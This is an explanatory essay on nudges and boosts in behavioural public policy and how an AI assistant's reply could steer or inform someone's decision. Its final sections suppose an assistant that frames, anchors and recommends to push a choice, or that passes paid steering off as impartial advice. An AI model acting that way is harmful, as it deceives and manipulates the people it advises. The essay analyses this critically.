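# Should AI assistants nudge or boost the people who ask them for advice?

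## What are nudges and boosts?

Nudges and boosts are ways to help people make better decisions without bans, payments or fines. A nudge changes how options are presented so that more people pick a particular one. A boost improves a person's own ability to choose. Both ideas come from behavioural public policy, the use of psychology and behavioural economics in government, where common examples involve pensions, food and medical tests. People now ask AI assistants about the same subjects. An assistant's answer to a question about a screening test may steer the person toward having it, or it may help them judge the next test on their own. We need precise definitions of nudges and boosts to tell which an answer does and to decide which it should do.

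### Nudges and the mind they assume

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought nudging to a wide readership in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Their central term, choice architecture, refers to how options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if the chooser does nothing. In the book's definition, quoted by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), a nudge is any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not.

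A designer can use the position of an item on a shelf or in a list in this way, or set a default, which is probably the most studied of these features. A default is the option a person receives by making no choice, such as enrolment in an employer's pension plan unless the employee opts out. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2016) cites data from a pension plan that automatically enrolled employees who had made no choice, though anyone could pick a different contribution rate. When the default contribution was 3% of pay, 28% of employees ended up at 3%, and when it was 6%, 49% ended up at 6%.

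Wording can have a similar effect. A surgeon may tell a heart patient that 90 of every 100 people who have an operation are alive five years later, or that 10 of every 100 are dead. People respond differently to such statements even though they give the same information. Psychologists call this framing. In one experiment, people rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat.

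All this rests on a particular picture of the mind. Starting in the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and many researchers after them, catalogued cases in which people's judgements depart from logic, probability theory or the standard model of rational choice. They traced the errors to heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use instead of full calculation. Kahneman later described the mind as two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and automatic, and prone to systematic error. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and could in principle catch the errors, but is often too sluggish to do so. Experts in medicine, business and politics show the same biases as everyone else, which proponents of this view take as a sign that even long experience does little to remove them.

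If that is right, training people seems hardly worth the effort. It makes more sense to leave the biases alone and arrange the options so that inertia or loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) leads people toward something they would want on reflection. This is also cheap, since one change to an enrolment form reaches a whole workforce. How well nudges work in general is less settled than their popularity suggests. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), a review of the field, accepts that the evidence for default effects is robust, but it also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence for nudging as a whole after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones.

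### Boosts and the people they assume

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff give the fullest account of the alternative, boosting, in their 2017 paper *Nudging and Boosting*. They define a boost as an intervention that aims to improve a person's competence and leaves them to decide how to act. The competence may be narrow, such as keeping a small business's accounts, or broad, such as understanding statistics. A boost can teach people a strategy or routine, change their environment by presenting information in a form they can reason with, or do both.

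By definition, a boost's purpose must also be visible to the person, who can take it up or decline it, so a boost cannot be covert. A default can influence someone who doesn't notice it, whereas learning a rule for reading test results takes attention and some effort.

This approach needs a more hopeful view of human reasoning, which its proponents find in the work of Herbert Simon. Simon argued that people with limited time, knowledge and computing power look for options that are good enough, and he called this bounded rationality. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition used the idea to identify errors in people's reasoning. Another group, around the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, used it to study which simple strategies work well in which environments. They argue that a rule that ignores most of the information can sometimes match a complicated model. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of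 a decision tree that uses at most four questions about a bank's finances to spot whether it is failing. It flagged 82% of the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis, but also 50% of those that survived. The task is difficult, and a more complex statistical model performed about as well.

Researchers also dispute what the catalogue of errors measured. Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s usually let people practise a task repeatedly, with feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later experiments mostly described a situation in a paragraph of text and asked for an answer, with little chance to learn. Herzog and Hertwig think this change of method probably helps explain why the verdict on human judgement became so negative. If so, some of the famous biases describe how people answer a puzzle the first time they see it, and are weaker evidence about whether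 they could be taught to do better.

The two camps can disagree about why the same policy works. On the Kahneman account, employees stick with a 6% pension default out of inertia. Researchers in the other tradition suggest that employees read the default as the employer's recommendation. Hertwig belongs to that second tradition, as Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig disclose, so the account of nudging given here comes largely from a rival. The boosting side agrees that people make bad decisions, but denies that the causes are so resistant to change that policy has to work around them.

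### Seven differences

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges and boosts on seven dimensions. They compare the clearest case of each, nudges that do not work by informing people and boosts meant to last.

| Dimension | Nudge (non-educative) | Boost (long-term) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research behind it | Evidence of systematic error and weak self-control | Evidence of competence within limits, and of ways to improve it |
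| Causal path | A change in choice architecture that makes use of a bias or of inertia | New skills, knowledge or decision tools, or a better environment |
| View of the mind | A fast system and a slow one | Processes that training can change |
| Reversibility | Behaviour returns to its earlier state when the nudge goes | The effect should persist |
| Ambition | Repair of a serious mistake in one setting | Competence for a whole domain, or for many |
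| Ethics | Possible cost to autonomy and transparency | Open by necessity; the person must cooperate and may refuse |

The rows are not independent, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge. Most follow from the top one, because an intervention that builds a competence will tend to last and to need cooperation. The ethics row is the most contested, and critics have also questioned whether nudges and boosts are as separate as the table makes them look.

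### One goal pursued both ways

Retirement saving shows the difference in practice, because one well-known nudge already exists and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch a boost to set against it.

The nudge is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi published in 2004. It makes use of several weaknesses, mainly present bias, a strong preference for rewards now over rewards later. This preference weakens when both rewards lie in the future. Many people would take one apple today over two next week, but would rather have two next week than one in three days. Employees who join the scheme therefore commit today to higher contributions later, with each increase timed to coincide with a pay rise, instead of giving up money now.

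The second obstacle is loss aversion. *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) points out that the scheme's timing weakens it, because contributions go up only when pay does and take-home pay may never visibly fall. Employees can leave whenever they like, but inertia keeps most of them in the scheme. In the original version, a consultant first discussed retirement plans with each employee and offered the scheme only to those who were reluctant to follow the advice. Among people who said they could not afford a pay cut, 79% joined.

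The scheme doesn't teach anyone how to save. An employee's contributions might rise for years without the employee understanding pensions any better. That isn't a flaw by the scheme's own standard, which is the amount in the account.

The savings boost is hypothetical. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff combine two components that other researchers had tested separately. One is teaching simple rules instead of a course on finance. This draws on a field experiment in the Dominican Republic, where the economists Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar gave owners of very small businesses one of two kinds of accounting training. The standard course covered double-entry bookkeeping, working capital and investment decisions. The other taught rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in two separate drawers and moving cash between them only with a written IOU, so that the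 owner could work out the month's profit by counting the business drawer. The owners who learned the rules became more likely to keep records and to separate their books, while the standard course produced no significant change. A retirement version would teach something like the 1/N rule, dividing savings equally among the available funds, instead of compound interest and portfolio theory.

The other component is a stronger sense of connection with one's future self. People who think of their future self as a stranger have little reason to save for retirement. Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves were more willing to take a later payment over an immediate one. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff want people to be able to call up that perspective on their own whenever a choice trades a small benefit now against a large cost later. This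 goes somewhat beyond the experiment, in which the researchers supplied the images.

Nobody knows whether the boost would raise savings as much as Save More Tomorrow, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say they are not predicting that it would. The boost also requires more effort from people, and it fails with anyone who lacks the time or interest to learn the rules. But what they learn could be of some use outside the workplace that runs the training. An employer could also combine the two, with automatic increases for everyone and training for those who want it.

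### The sepsis problem

Boosts come in two kinds, and a medical puzzle illustrates the difference. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used the puzzle in a 2001 training study, and Herzog and Hertwig work through it in their review.

A doctor in an outpatient clinic knows that over the past year 10% of walk-in patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient arrives with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. According to the clinic's records, the chance of such symptoms is 80% for someone with sepsis and 10% for someone without it. How likely is it that this patient has sepsis?

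Someone who overlooks how rare sepsis is will answer something near 80%. The correct answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It divides the probability of having both sepsis and the symptoms by the probability of having the symptoms at all:

P(sepsis | symptoms) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Few people can do this in their heads, or remember what goes in the denominator. The same problem becomes much easier with a count of imaginary patients:

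- Take 100 walk-in patients. Ten have sepsis and 90 do not.
- Of the 10 with sepsis, 80% show the symptoms. That makes 8 patients, with 2 who show none.
- Of the 90 without sepsis, 10% show the symptoms anyway. That makes 9 patients, with 81 who show none.
- So 17 patients have the symptoms, and 8 of those 17 have sepsis, which is 47%.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They help because each number already contains the base rate, the share of patients who have the disease. The 9 false alarms outnumber the 8 true cases because people without sepsis outnumber those with it nine to one. The percentages in the original wording, 80% and 10%, don't show this difference in group size.

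Suppose a hospital leaflet or a colleague gives the doctor the figures as natural frequencies: 8 of every 17 patients with these symptoms have sepsis. This is a short-term boost, because it aims only to improve the doctor's judgement of the problem at hand. In a series of experiments, changing the format without any instruction improved the inferences of students, patients, doctors and lawyers. However, a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that only 24% of participants got the right answer with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

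Suppose the doctor moves to a clinic where only 1% of walk-in patients have sepsis, and the symptoms are as common as before both among patients with sepsis and among those without it. The figure of 8 in 17 is now far too high. A doctor who has learned the conversion can redo it for 1,000 patients. Ten have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the 990 without sepsis, 99 show the symptoms. So 8 of the 107 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or about 7%. Long-term boosts are meant to teach lasting skills like this one. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught it with a computer tutorial that took less than two hours, and performance had not dropped when they retested people after 15 weeks.

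Later research gives some support to the idea that how long people retain a skill depends on the procedure they learn. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio reports an experiment in which 113 students learned to solve a mammogram problem with Bayes' theorem, a two-by-two table, or one of two frequency diagrams. All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had likewise found that training in the formula transferred to new problems as well as training in frequencies did, but that its effects were less stable over time. The choice of diagram may matter too. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* compares four courses, all of which improved students' performance, and the one built around a "double tree" improved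 it most.

### Educative nudges and self-nudging

Some interventions don't fit neatly into either column of the table. Sunstein uses the term "educative nudge" for a nudge that works by giving people information, such as a warning, a reminder or a nutrition label. These fit Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, since a label removes no options and is easy to ignore. But unlike a default, a label relies on the reader to think.

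Sunstein has written that "some of the best nudges are boosts", referring to informative disclosures. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede much of this. They think educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, because both are local fixes that require a little motivation and skill. They add that information alone is often not enough. Almost nobody learns anything from a software licence agreement, even though it discloses everything, and the same may be true of a health leaflet full of conditional probabilities. But they still distinguish long-term boosts from nudges. A government can require a clear label on one product, but it cannot control how every drug company, doctor and patient group presents its numbers. A person who knows how to read risk figures has some protection where labelling rules don't apply.

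Self-nudging combines features of nudges and boosts. Samuli Reijula and Hertwig proposed in 2022 that people can learn how nudges work and then arrange their own choice architecture to serve their goals. Someone who wants to eat less chocolate can put it on a high shelf at the back of a cupboard. The techniques are the same as in nudging (defaults, friction and position), but the person affected also designs the arrangement and knows what it is for.

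A phone app called one sec lets people nudge themselves. Users choose which apps they would like to open less. Whenever they try to open one, they have to wait a few seconds and then choose whether to go on. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks users were opening the chosen apps 57% less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. Herzog and Hertwig count self-nudging as a boost because the person gains the competence to design an environment. The delay itself is an ordinary nudge, and if the user deletes the app, the old habit may well come back, but the user will still know how to set up such a delay again.

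### The reversibility criterion

Real interventions often mix these elements, so Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a rule of thumb for telling nudges from boosts, the reversibility criterion. If a working intervention is removed, everything else stays the same, and behaviour goes back to what it was before, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost.

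A nudge changes a person's surroundings but not their skills or motives, so nothing keeps the behaviour in place once the surroundings change back. A boost changes the person, so its effect can last after the intervention ends. To test this in the pension case, one would end the automatic increases and see how much employees then chose to save. In the sepsis case, one would give the doctor a new problem stated in percentages, without the ready-made frequencies, and see whether the doctor still got it right.

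That rule needs the word "probably" because it has exceptions. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that a nudge repeated day after day may leave people with a habit. A worker who has eaten salad for two years because the canteen put it first might keep eating it after the canteen moves it. Under the criterion, this would count as a boosting side effect of a nudge, even though no one set out to teach anything. A person may also keep a competence but decline to use it because the behaviour it makes possible does not fit their values. An observer who counted only behaviour would then mistake a successful boost for a failed one.

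Short-term boosts are harder to classify by this test. A doctor who was handed 8 in 17 and never learned the conversion will do no better than before on the next problem, so the clear leaflet counts as a nudge, even though it helped the doctor understand the case and pushed toward no particular treatment. The criterion suits the long-term boosts for which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff devised it, but it is a poor guide to whether someone understood a decision while making it. It is also hard to apply in practice to a product that people use every day.

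### Why an assistant could do either

A canteen can nudge by moving the fruit, and a pension provider by changing a form. An assistant that answers in words can nudge too, because much of choice architecture consists of words. Its reply puts some option first, and it describes an operation by how many patients survive or how many die. If the reply ends with a recommendation, following it takes the least effort, so the recommendation works somewhat like a default. Boosts also consist largely of words. The natural frequencies in the sepsis problem take up a few lines of text, and so does the method for producing them.

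Cancer screening shows how similar nudges and boosts can be. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a study in which people read about a test that would cut their risk of dying from a certain cancer. When told that it reduced the risk by about a third, 80% said they would probably have the test, but only 53% said so when told that it reduced the risk from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000, which is the same benefit. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig make the same point about mammography for women over 50, where a "20% reduction" in deaths from breast cancer means a fall from 5 in 1,000 women to 4 in 1,000 over ten years.

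An assistant could answer a question about mammograms with the 20% figure alone. That would be a nudge toward screening, and it relies on the person not asking "20% of what?". Giving the 5 and the 4 instead would be a short-term boost. The assistant could also add a rule of asking for the absolute risks whenever someone quotes a relative risk. Herzog and Hertwig's *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken* presents this as a boost in its own right. The rule fits in one sentence and applies to any drug, diet or vaccine the person reads about afterwards. It becomes a long-term boost only if the person remembers and uses it, which no one can tell from the reply alone.

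## Does the distinction hold, and does it carry moral weight?

An assistant that gives absolute risks when asked about mammograms provides a short-term boost. It also changes how it presents an option, so the same answer is a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. If one answer can be both, the distinction may be of little use for judging advice. Even if the distinction holds, we might not be able to use it to decide which kind of advice treats people better.

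### Are boosts a kind of nudge?

Sunstein claims that some of the best nudges are boosts. In a passage that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff quote, he describes educative nudges as strengthening the deliberate System 2, and as attempts to "improve people's capacity to make choices for themselves". His example is statistical information framed so that people can understand it, which natural frequencies provide. If he is right, boosting is a kind of nudging, and the comparison is between nudges that inform people and other nudges.

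Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept this for short-term boosts and deny it for long-term ones. They describe what a long-term boost leaves behind with Sunstein's own phrase, a "capital stock" that people can draw on when they like. They add that words such as "competence" and "skills" don't appear in the index of *Nudge*. Their absence is fair evidence of what Thaler and Sunstein cared about in 2008, but only weakly supports a limit on what their concept can cover.

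The reply succeeds for long-term boosts, because a nudge has to change the choice architecture and a lesson given weeks before a decision does not change how anyone presents the options. But the reply also changes the distinction to one between help that stays in the situation and help that the person takes with them, which groups short-term boosts with defaults.

The same intervention can boost one person and nudge another. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) lists longer family meals as a boost, because children ate more fruit and vegetables when meals lasted ten minutes longer. In *The ethics of boost*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) objects that the children have gained no skill, while the parent who plans the meal has gained one and uses it to nudge them. Smaller plates, a standard example of a nudge, would "boost" the parent in the same way. An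 assistant that tells a parent how to get a child to eat vegetables may therefore be boosting the parent by teaching them to nudge the child.

### Habits and forgotten skills

The reversibility criterion runs into trouble with nudges that leave a habit and with skills that fade.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count such habits as a boosting side effect, and suggest that years in a scheme like Save More Tomorrow might even make people feel able to save. But people can keep a habit without gaining any competence, as when someone who keeps choosing salad at the canteen may know no more about food than before.

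Banerjee, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2024), in *It's time we put agency into Behavioural Public Policy*, offer a better way to think about the case. They borrow a standard account from the philosophy of action, on which people act intentionally when they accept the cause of their behaviour as a reason for it. Someone who switches on a light to find out what made a noise meets this condition, while someone who brushes against the switch does not. A habit can count as intentional if the person set out to acquire it, or notices it later and approves. The salad habit therefore counts if the worker realises how it began and is glad of it. Otherwise it is only an effect of the canteen's arrangement that has continued after the arrangement ended.

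Fading skills, like those of Ruscio's students who learned Bayes' theorem, create the opposite problem. A strict reading of the criterion would make their lesson a boost on the first day and something closer to a nudge a month later, even though no one steered the students toward a choice. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define a boost by what it targets and treat persistence only as a sign of one, so a lesson that people forget is still a boost, though a failed one. Any claim that an effect "persists" also needs to include when the effect was measured.

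The criterion, then, measures one property, while part of the contrast between nudges and boosts concerns another, which is whether the influence works through the person's own reasoning. The two properties can come apart, as these examples show:

| | Effect ends with the intervention | Effect outlasts the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Works through the person's reasoning | Risk figures given as natural frequencies | Training in how to convert percentages into counts |
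| Does not depend on it | A pension default | A habit left by a canteen's layout |

Most of the dispute over educative nudges concerns the top left cell. Sunstein can accurately call the interventions there nudges because their effects are local, and his critics can accurately call them boosts because they inform people.

### Does the type settle the ethics?

Advocates of boosting usually claim that boosts are also more respectful of people. *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference*, a paper in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, denies that sorting interventions by type settles which of them are liberal, meaning compatible with people's freedom to run their own lives. Bovens defends a similar conclusion, and his argument starts from a case that the boosting side has already accepted:

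1. Self-nudging counts as a boost. A person who hides the chocolate from themselves is using their own laziness for their own ends, so making use of a weakness cannot be wrong in itself.
2. People can also license someone else to do it. A man who asks his wife to plan meals that will make him eat better is still deciding for himself.
3. The same holds for someone who picks an employer because its canteen encourages healthy eating.
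4. Citizens choose a government together, and it may nudge them on their behalf. To protect those who object, the nudges should be transparent and easy to resist.
5. A nudge can therefore be as acceptable as a boost. To judge either one, we have to look at the details of the policy and its setting.

The fourth step is the weakest, because someone who voted against the government has not authorized its nudges in the way the husband authorized his wife's cooking. Bovens adds transparency and easy resistance as conditions to address this, but a boost meets both by definition. The argument therefore shows that a nudge is as acceptable as a boost when it has the features that every boost must have. This refutes the idea that nudges are always worse, but whether an intervention is a nudge or a boost remains a rough guide to whether it needs checking.

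Boosts need scrutiny too. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that pupils have no right to refuse a boost in a compulsory school curriculum, and that people can use a competence to restrict someone else's autonomy. Learning also takes attention. An employee who must spend an evening studying fund charges to get a decent pension may feel less free than a colleague whose employer chose a sensible default, if both would rather do something else.

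### Transparency, consent and reasons

Defenders of nudging often point out that nudges can work even when people know about them. Ivankovic and Engelen (2019) reply that this doesn't address the main worry about transparency, which is about legitimacy. People can't scrutinise or contest a government's influence on them if they can't notice it. Sunstein answers that nudges are generally open and always leave people free to choose otherwise. One of his examples is a GPS device, which recommends a route that the driver can ignore.

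A GPS is about as open as a nudge can be. Defaults are harder to defend as open. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish between seeing that an intervention exists and seeing how it affects one's behaviour. An employee can read all of an enrolment form without suspecting that the default contribution printed on it has influenced how much they save.

According to Banerjee and colleagues, a boost succeeds only if a person accepts the training, acquires the competence and then uses it when a problem arises. The person therefore consents in stages and can stop the process at any of them. A default requires no decision, and it often works best on people who don't make one.

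This disagreement rests on different ideas of what it means to respect agency. Sunstein holds that people keep their agency as long as they can choose otherwise, while Banerjee and colleagues hold that people must also be acting on reasons they accept. A pension default passes Sunstein's test but may fail the stricter one, because few employees would give "it was already filled in" as their reason for saving 6%. The economist Amartya Sen's idea of "reasoned scrutiny" supports the stricter test. Sen holds that rational people examine their goals and values as well as their actions, and an influence that works only while it goes unexamined leaves no room for that. The main argument against the stricter test is that a better outcome may be worth some loss of scrutiny if people left to their own reasoning would harm themselves or others.

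A designer does not always have to choose between the two. Banerjee and colleagues suggest either showing people features of the default that give them a reason to accept it, or replacing it with an influence they would accept. They also discuss "nudge+", which combines a nudge with an invitation to think about it. A pension form could keep the 6% default, explain why the employer chose that figure, and ask whether it suits the employee. Employees could still keep the default by doing nothing, but they would have been given a reason for it.

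### The 2025 exchange

The dispute sharpened in 2025, when Hertwig and colleagues argued in *Behavioural Public Policy* that governments should move from nudging to boosting. They mainly criticized what they call the deficit model, the view that people's reasoning and motivation are too poor to rely on. They illustrated its harm with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain. Officials feared that the public would soon tire of restrictions, and the government did not order people to stay at home until 23 March 2020. Adherence stayed high, helped by a sense of shared identity. Hertwig and colleagues link the delay to possibly tens of thousands of unnecessary deaths.

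This is good evidence against pessimistic assumptions about people, but weaker evidence against nudging, because the delay wasn't a nudge and a government could use defaults without believing that its citizens tire easily. Hertwig and colleagues also accept that competence is not enough by itself. Knowing that fresh air reduces infection, for example, doesn't help much in a building whose windows don't open.

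Bovens's reply turned to breast cancer screening. He describes an infographic by Mike Pearson that shows what happens to 200 women with and without it:

| Outcome among 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Go through treatment and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer they never learn about, and avoid needless treatment | 0 | 3 |

Screening saves one life in the group, and three women go through treatment they didn't need. (The benefit is larger than the 1 in 1,000 over ten years quoted earlier because such estimates depend on the women and the period covered.) The graphic also shows that 11 of the 12 survivors in the screened group would have lived anyway. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, though its leaflet gives the figures for lives saved and needless treatments in words. Bovens suspects that the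 health service feared the graphic would put women off screening. By the leaflet's figures, screening saves about 1,300 lives a year across the country and leads to about 4,000 needless treatments. Bovens suggests that a health service might reasonably "boost a bit less" when fuller understanding would lead to more deaths.

The boosting side answered that even this graphic leaves out the false alarms among women who have no cancer, and the distress and further tests that follow. It also argued that women weigh these harms differently, so institutions with interests of their own should not make the trade-off for them. This is persuasive, because a woman who would rather accept a 1 in 200 risk of a preventable death than a 3 in 200 risk of needless treatment has made no mistake. But the answer also strengthens Bovens's case in one respect, because whoever chooses which numbers go into a boost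 may steer people by that choice, even if every number is true and clear.

Bovens also objected that boosts, like nudges, try to change individuals and can distract from unequal school funding or a lack of healthy food in poor areas. Supporters of boosting replied that they had never opposed laws or taxes and saw boosts as one tool among several. Hallsworth asks more generally, in *The Real Opportunities for Empowering People through Behavioral Science*, whether the debate over "nudges versus boosts" misses the choices that matter most.

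### What works, and what lasts

If nudges worked far better than boosts, preferring boosts on moral grounds would mean accepting much worse results. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because estimates of how well nudges work have fallen so far. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of choice architecture and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence for an overall effect remained.

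An average near zero can still include some nudges that work. Defaults have the best record, as even advocates of boosting accept. Sunstein (2016), a leading advocate of nudging, goes further in *The Council of Psychological Advisers*. He says that default rules, simplification and social norms have had larger effects than significant economic incentives, but he limits this claim to "some contexts". Whether a nudge appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that automatic enrolment gets more people into pension plans but does not necessarily raise their contribution rate. The correction by Maier and colleagues covers only nudges, and the published record on boosts could be too favourable for the same reason.

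Trials that test a nudge and a boost side by side avoid some of these problems. *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* (Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2026) followed 140 student dwellings in Stockholm for 24 weeks, with 46 assigned to a nudge, 44 to a boost and 50 to no intervention. Students in the nudge group saw each week how their electricity use compared with the average and with the most efficient 15%, next to a smiling or frowning face. Students in the boost group received stickers to put near the stove, sink, fridge and shower. Each sticker had a code that led to a new tip every week, such as one on defrosting a freezer.

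The team predicted that the boost would save more electricity than the nudge and that its lead would grow as students learned, but neither happened. Compared with the control group, whose consumption rose as winter set in, the nudge saved 2.02 kWh a week and the boost 1.86 kWh. Each is around a tenth of the median weekly use before the trial, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Savings came mainly from students who had used a lot of electricity to begin with. Among them, the boost saved about 4 kWh a week and the nudge about 3. Only the boost's effect was statistically significant, but the gap between the two is too small to show that the boost was better.

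Both effects also faded while the interventions were still running. In weeks 12 to 17, the last period that Paunov and colleagues analysed separately, neither group differed clearly from the control group. Students scanned fewer and fewer codes after about two and a half months. On a quiz about saving energy, the boost group gained about 2 points relative to the control group, a borderline significant result, and did not clearly beat the nudge group.

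So the boost changed behaviour with little sign that it had raised competence. It may have worked partly as a nudge, since a sticker on the fridge is a reminder even if nobody scans it, and the boost group also saw a weekly chart of its own consumption. The trial provides little evidence about reversibility, because Paunov and colleagues report no readings from after the feedback and tips stopped.

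A smaller study did measure whether effects lasted after the intervention ended. Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) compared two ways to get hospital nurses to clean their hands, a nudge that reframed the message and a boost to risk literacy. Both improved compliance. The nudge had the stronger immediate effect, while the boost's effect held for a week after the researchers removed it. The reversibility criterion predicts this pattern, but the researchers call the finding tentative. The study covered three wards for four weeks and did not assign nurses at random, and one week is a short time to test whether people retain what they learned.

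### What carries over to advice

These trials do not justify assuming that a reply meant to teach will change behaviour more, or for longer, than one meant to steer. It is more useful to ask separately what reasons an assistant's reply gives, what permission the person gave for it, and what the person keeps from it. Judging the reply does not require a view on whether people reason well or badly.

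Suppose someone asks whether to have a mammogram and the assistant recommends it. If the reply gives the number of deaths prevented and the number of needless treatments, the person can examine the reasons and disagree. If it gives only a relative risk in a confident tone, the person may well follow it, but for reasons they might not accept if they saw them. Both replies recommend the mammogram, so we can't tell whether advice respects a person's judgement just from the fact that it includes a recommendation.

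Permission matters too. Someone who writes "just tell me what most doctors would advise" has asked to be steered, much as the husband did when he handed over the meal planning. The request covers only that question and that person's goals, so it does not allow the company behind the assistant to favour a clinic that pays it. Bovens's condition of transparency is also harder to meet in conversation than on a form. Anyone can see a pre-filled box, but a person who reads a single reply can't easily tell which figures it left out.

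A reply can be honest, clear and just what someone asked for without making them any better at judging the next test. That may be acceptable to a person who wanted help with one decision, but it gives the developer no grounds for saying that the assistant has made its users more competent.

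## How does an assistant's reply steer the decision at hand?

The alternatives an assistant's reply names, the figures it starts from, its tone and the question it ends on can all steer people's decisions, as well as its order, framing and recommendation. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, chatbots changed a large share of people's choices, though the biggest changes came from chatbots that did more than arrange true facts.

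### One question, two replies

Imagine someone has two job offers and asks an assistant which to take. An insurance company offers £42,000 a year and a 20-minute commute. A start-up offers £48,000 and a 50-minute commute, and has an 80% chance of still being in business in two years. Two replies could use exactly these facts and steer the person toward different jobs.

| Part of the reply | Leaning toward the start-up | Leaning toward the insurer |
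|---|---|---|
| Alternatives named | Accept the start-up's offer, ask it for more, or join the insurer | Accept the insurer's offer, ask it to match the higher salary, or join the start-up |
| Order | Start-up first | Insurer first |
| Gain or loss wording | "An 80% chance that it's still in business in two years" | "A 20% chance that it closes within two years" |
| Numerical anchor | Starts from £48,000, so the insurer pays £6,000 less | Starts from 20 minutes, so the start-up costs an extra hour a day |
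| Recommendation | "I'd take the start-up" | "I'd take the insurer" |
| Tone of confidence | "The pay clearly settles it" | "The risk clearly settles it" |
| Suggested next question | "Shall I draft your acceptance?" | "Shall I list what could go wrong at the start-up?" |

Neither reply mentions staying in the current job or waiting for a third offer, and these omissions are as hard to spot as a missing figure. ProMarket makes a similar point about conversational shopping systems, which rank and frame products within a single account of what to buy. In an experiment it describes, people who asked such a system for advice tended to spend more, even when they did not get better products.

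A numerical anchor is a figure that people start from when they judge other figures, and their judgments tend to stay too close to it. Starting from £48,000 makes the insurer's salary look like a loss, and starting from the shorter commute makes the start-up's journey look like one. The stated recommendation works much like a default, and the word "clearly" suggests that the person needn't check it.

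The closing question affects what happens next because it is easy to say yes. Saying yes to the question in the first reply moves the person from deciding to accepting, while saying yes to the one in the second fills the rest of the conversation with the start-up's risks.

Direct evidence shows that some of these features affect people's decisions in conversation. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, put six classic decision problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot and found both framing effects and status quo bias, the tendency to stay with whichever option the question presents as the current one. Three problems tested framing, including one that gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. The other three, including a choice of job offers, tested status quo bias.

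Before the main question, some participants had to compare several musicians, whose fees and number of shows the chatbot described in relation to one another. They found this more demanding than the yes-or-no questions other participants answered, and it strengthened the biases on some of the problems. A person who has spent half an hour going through contracts with an assistant may therefore be easier to steer at the end of the conversation than at the start. However, the choices in this experiment were hypothetical, so it is better evidence of whether the biases survive in a chat than of how many people would take a different job.

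### Nudge, argument and deception

A nudge, an argument and a deception could all lead the person to choose the start-up. An argument does it by giving a reason. If the assistant says that the extra £6,000 would help with the deposit on a flat the person has mentioned, they can ask themselves how much the flat matters and reject the argument if it matters little. The gain and loss wordings in the table state the same fact, so neither gives a better reason. If people choose differently depending on which one they read, the wording has nudged them.

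Both an invented survival rate and a set of true statements can deceive someone by giving them a false belief. If a start-up pays the assistant's developer for every recruit, a reply about a job there that passes for impartial advice deceives the person about its purpose, even if the salary and commute it gives are accurate. Drawing on earlier philosophical work, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) argue in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed.

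One way to tell the three apart is to imagine explaining to the person what the reply did and why. The argument about the flat would be as strong as before. The order of the two offers might still have some effect, as defaults can even when people know about them. But few people would still trust the recommendation once they learned that the start-up had paid for it.

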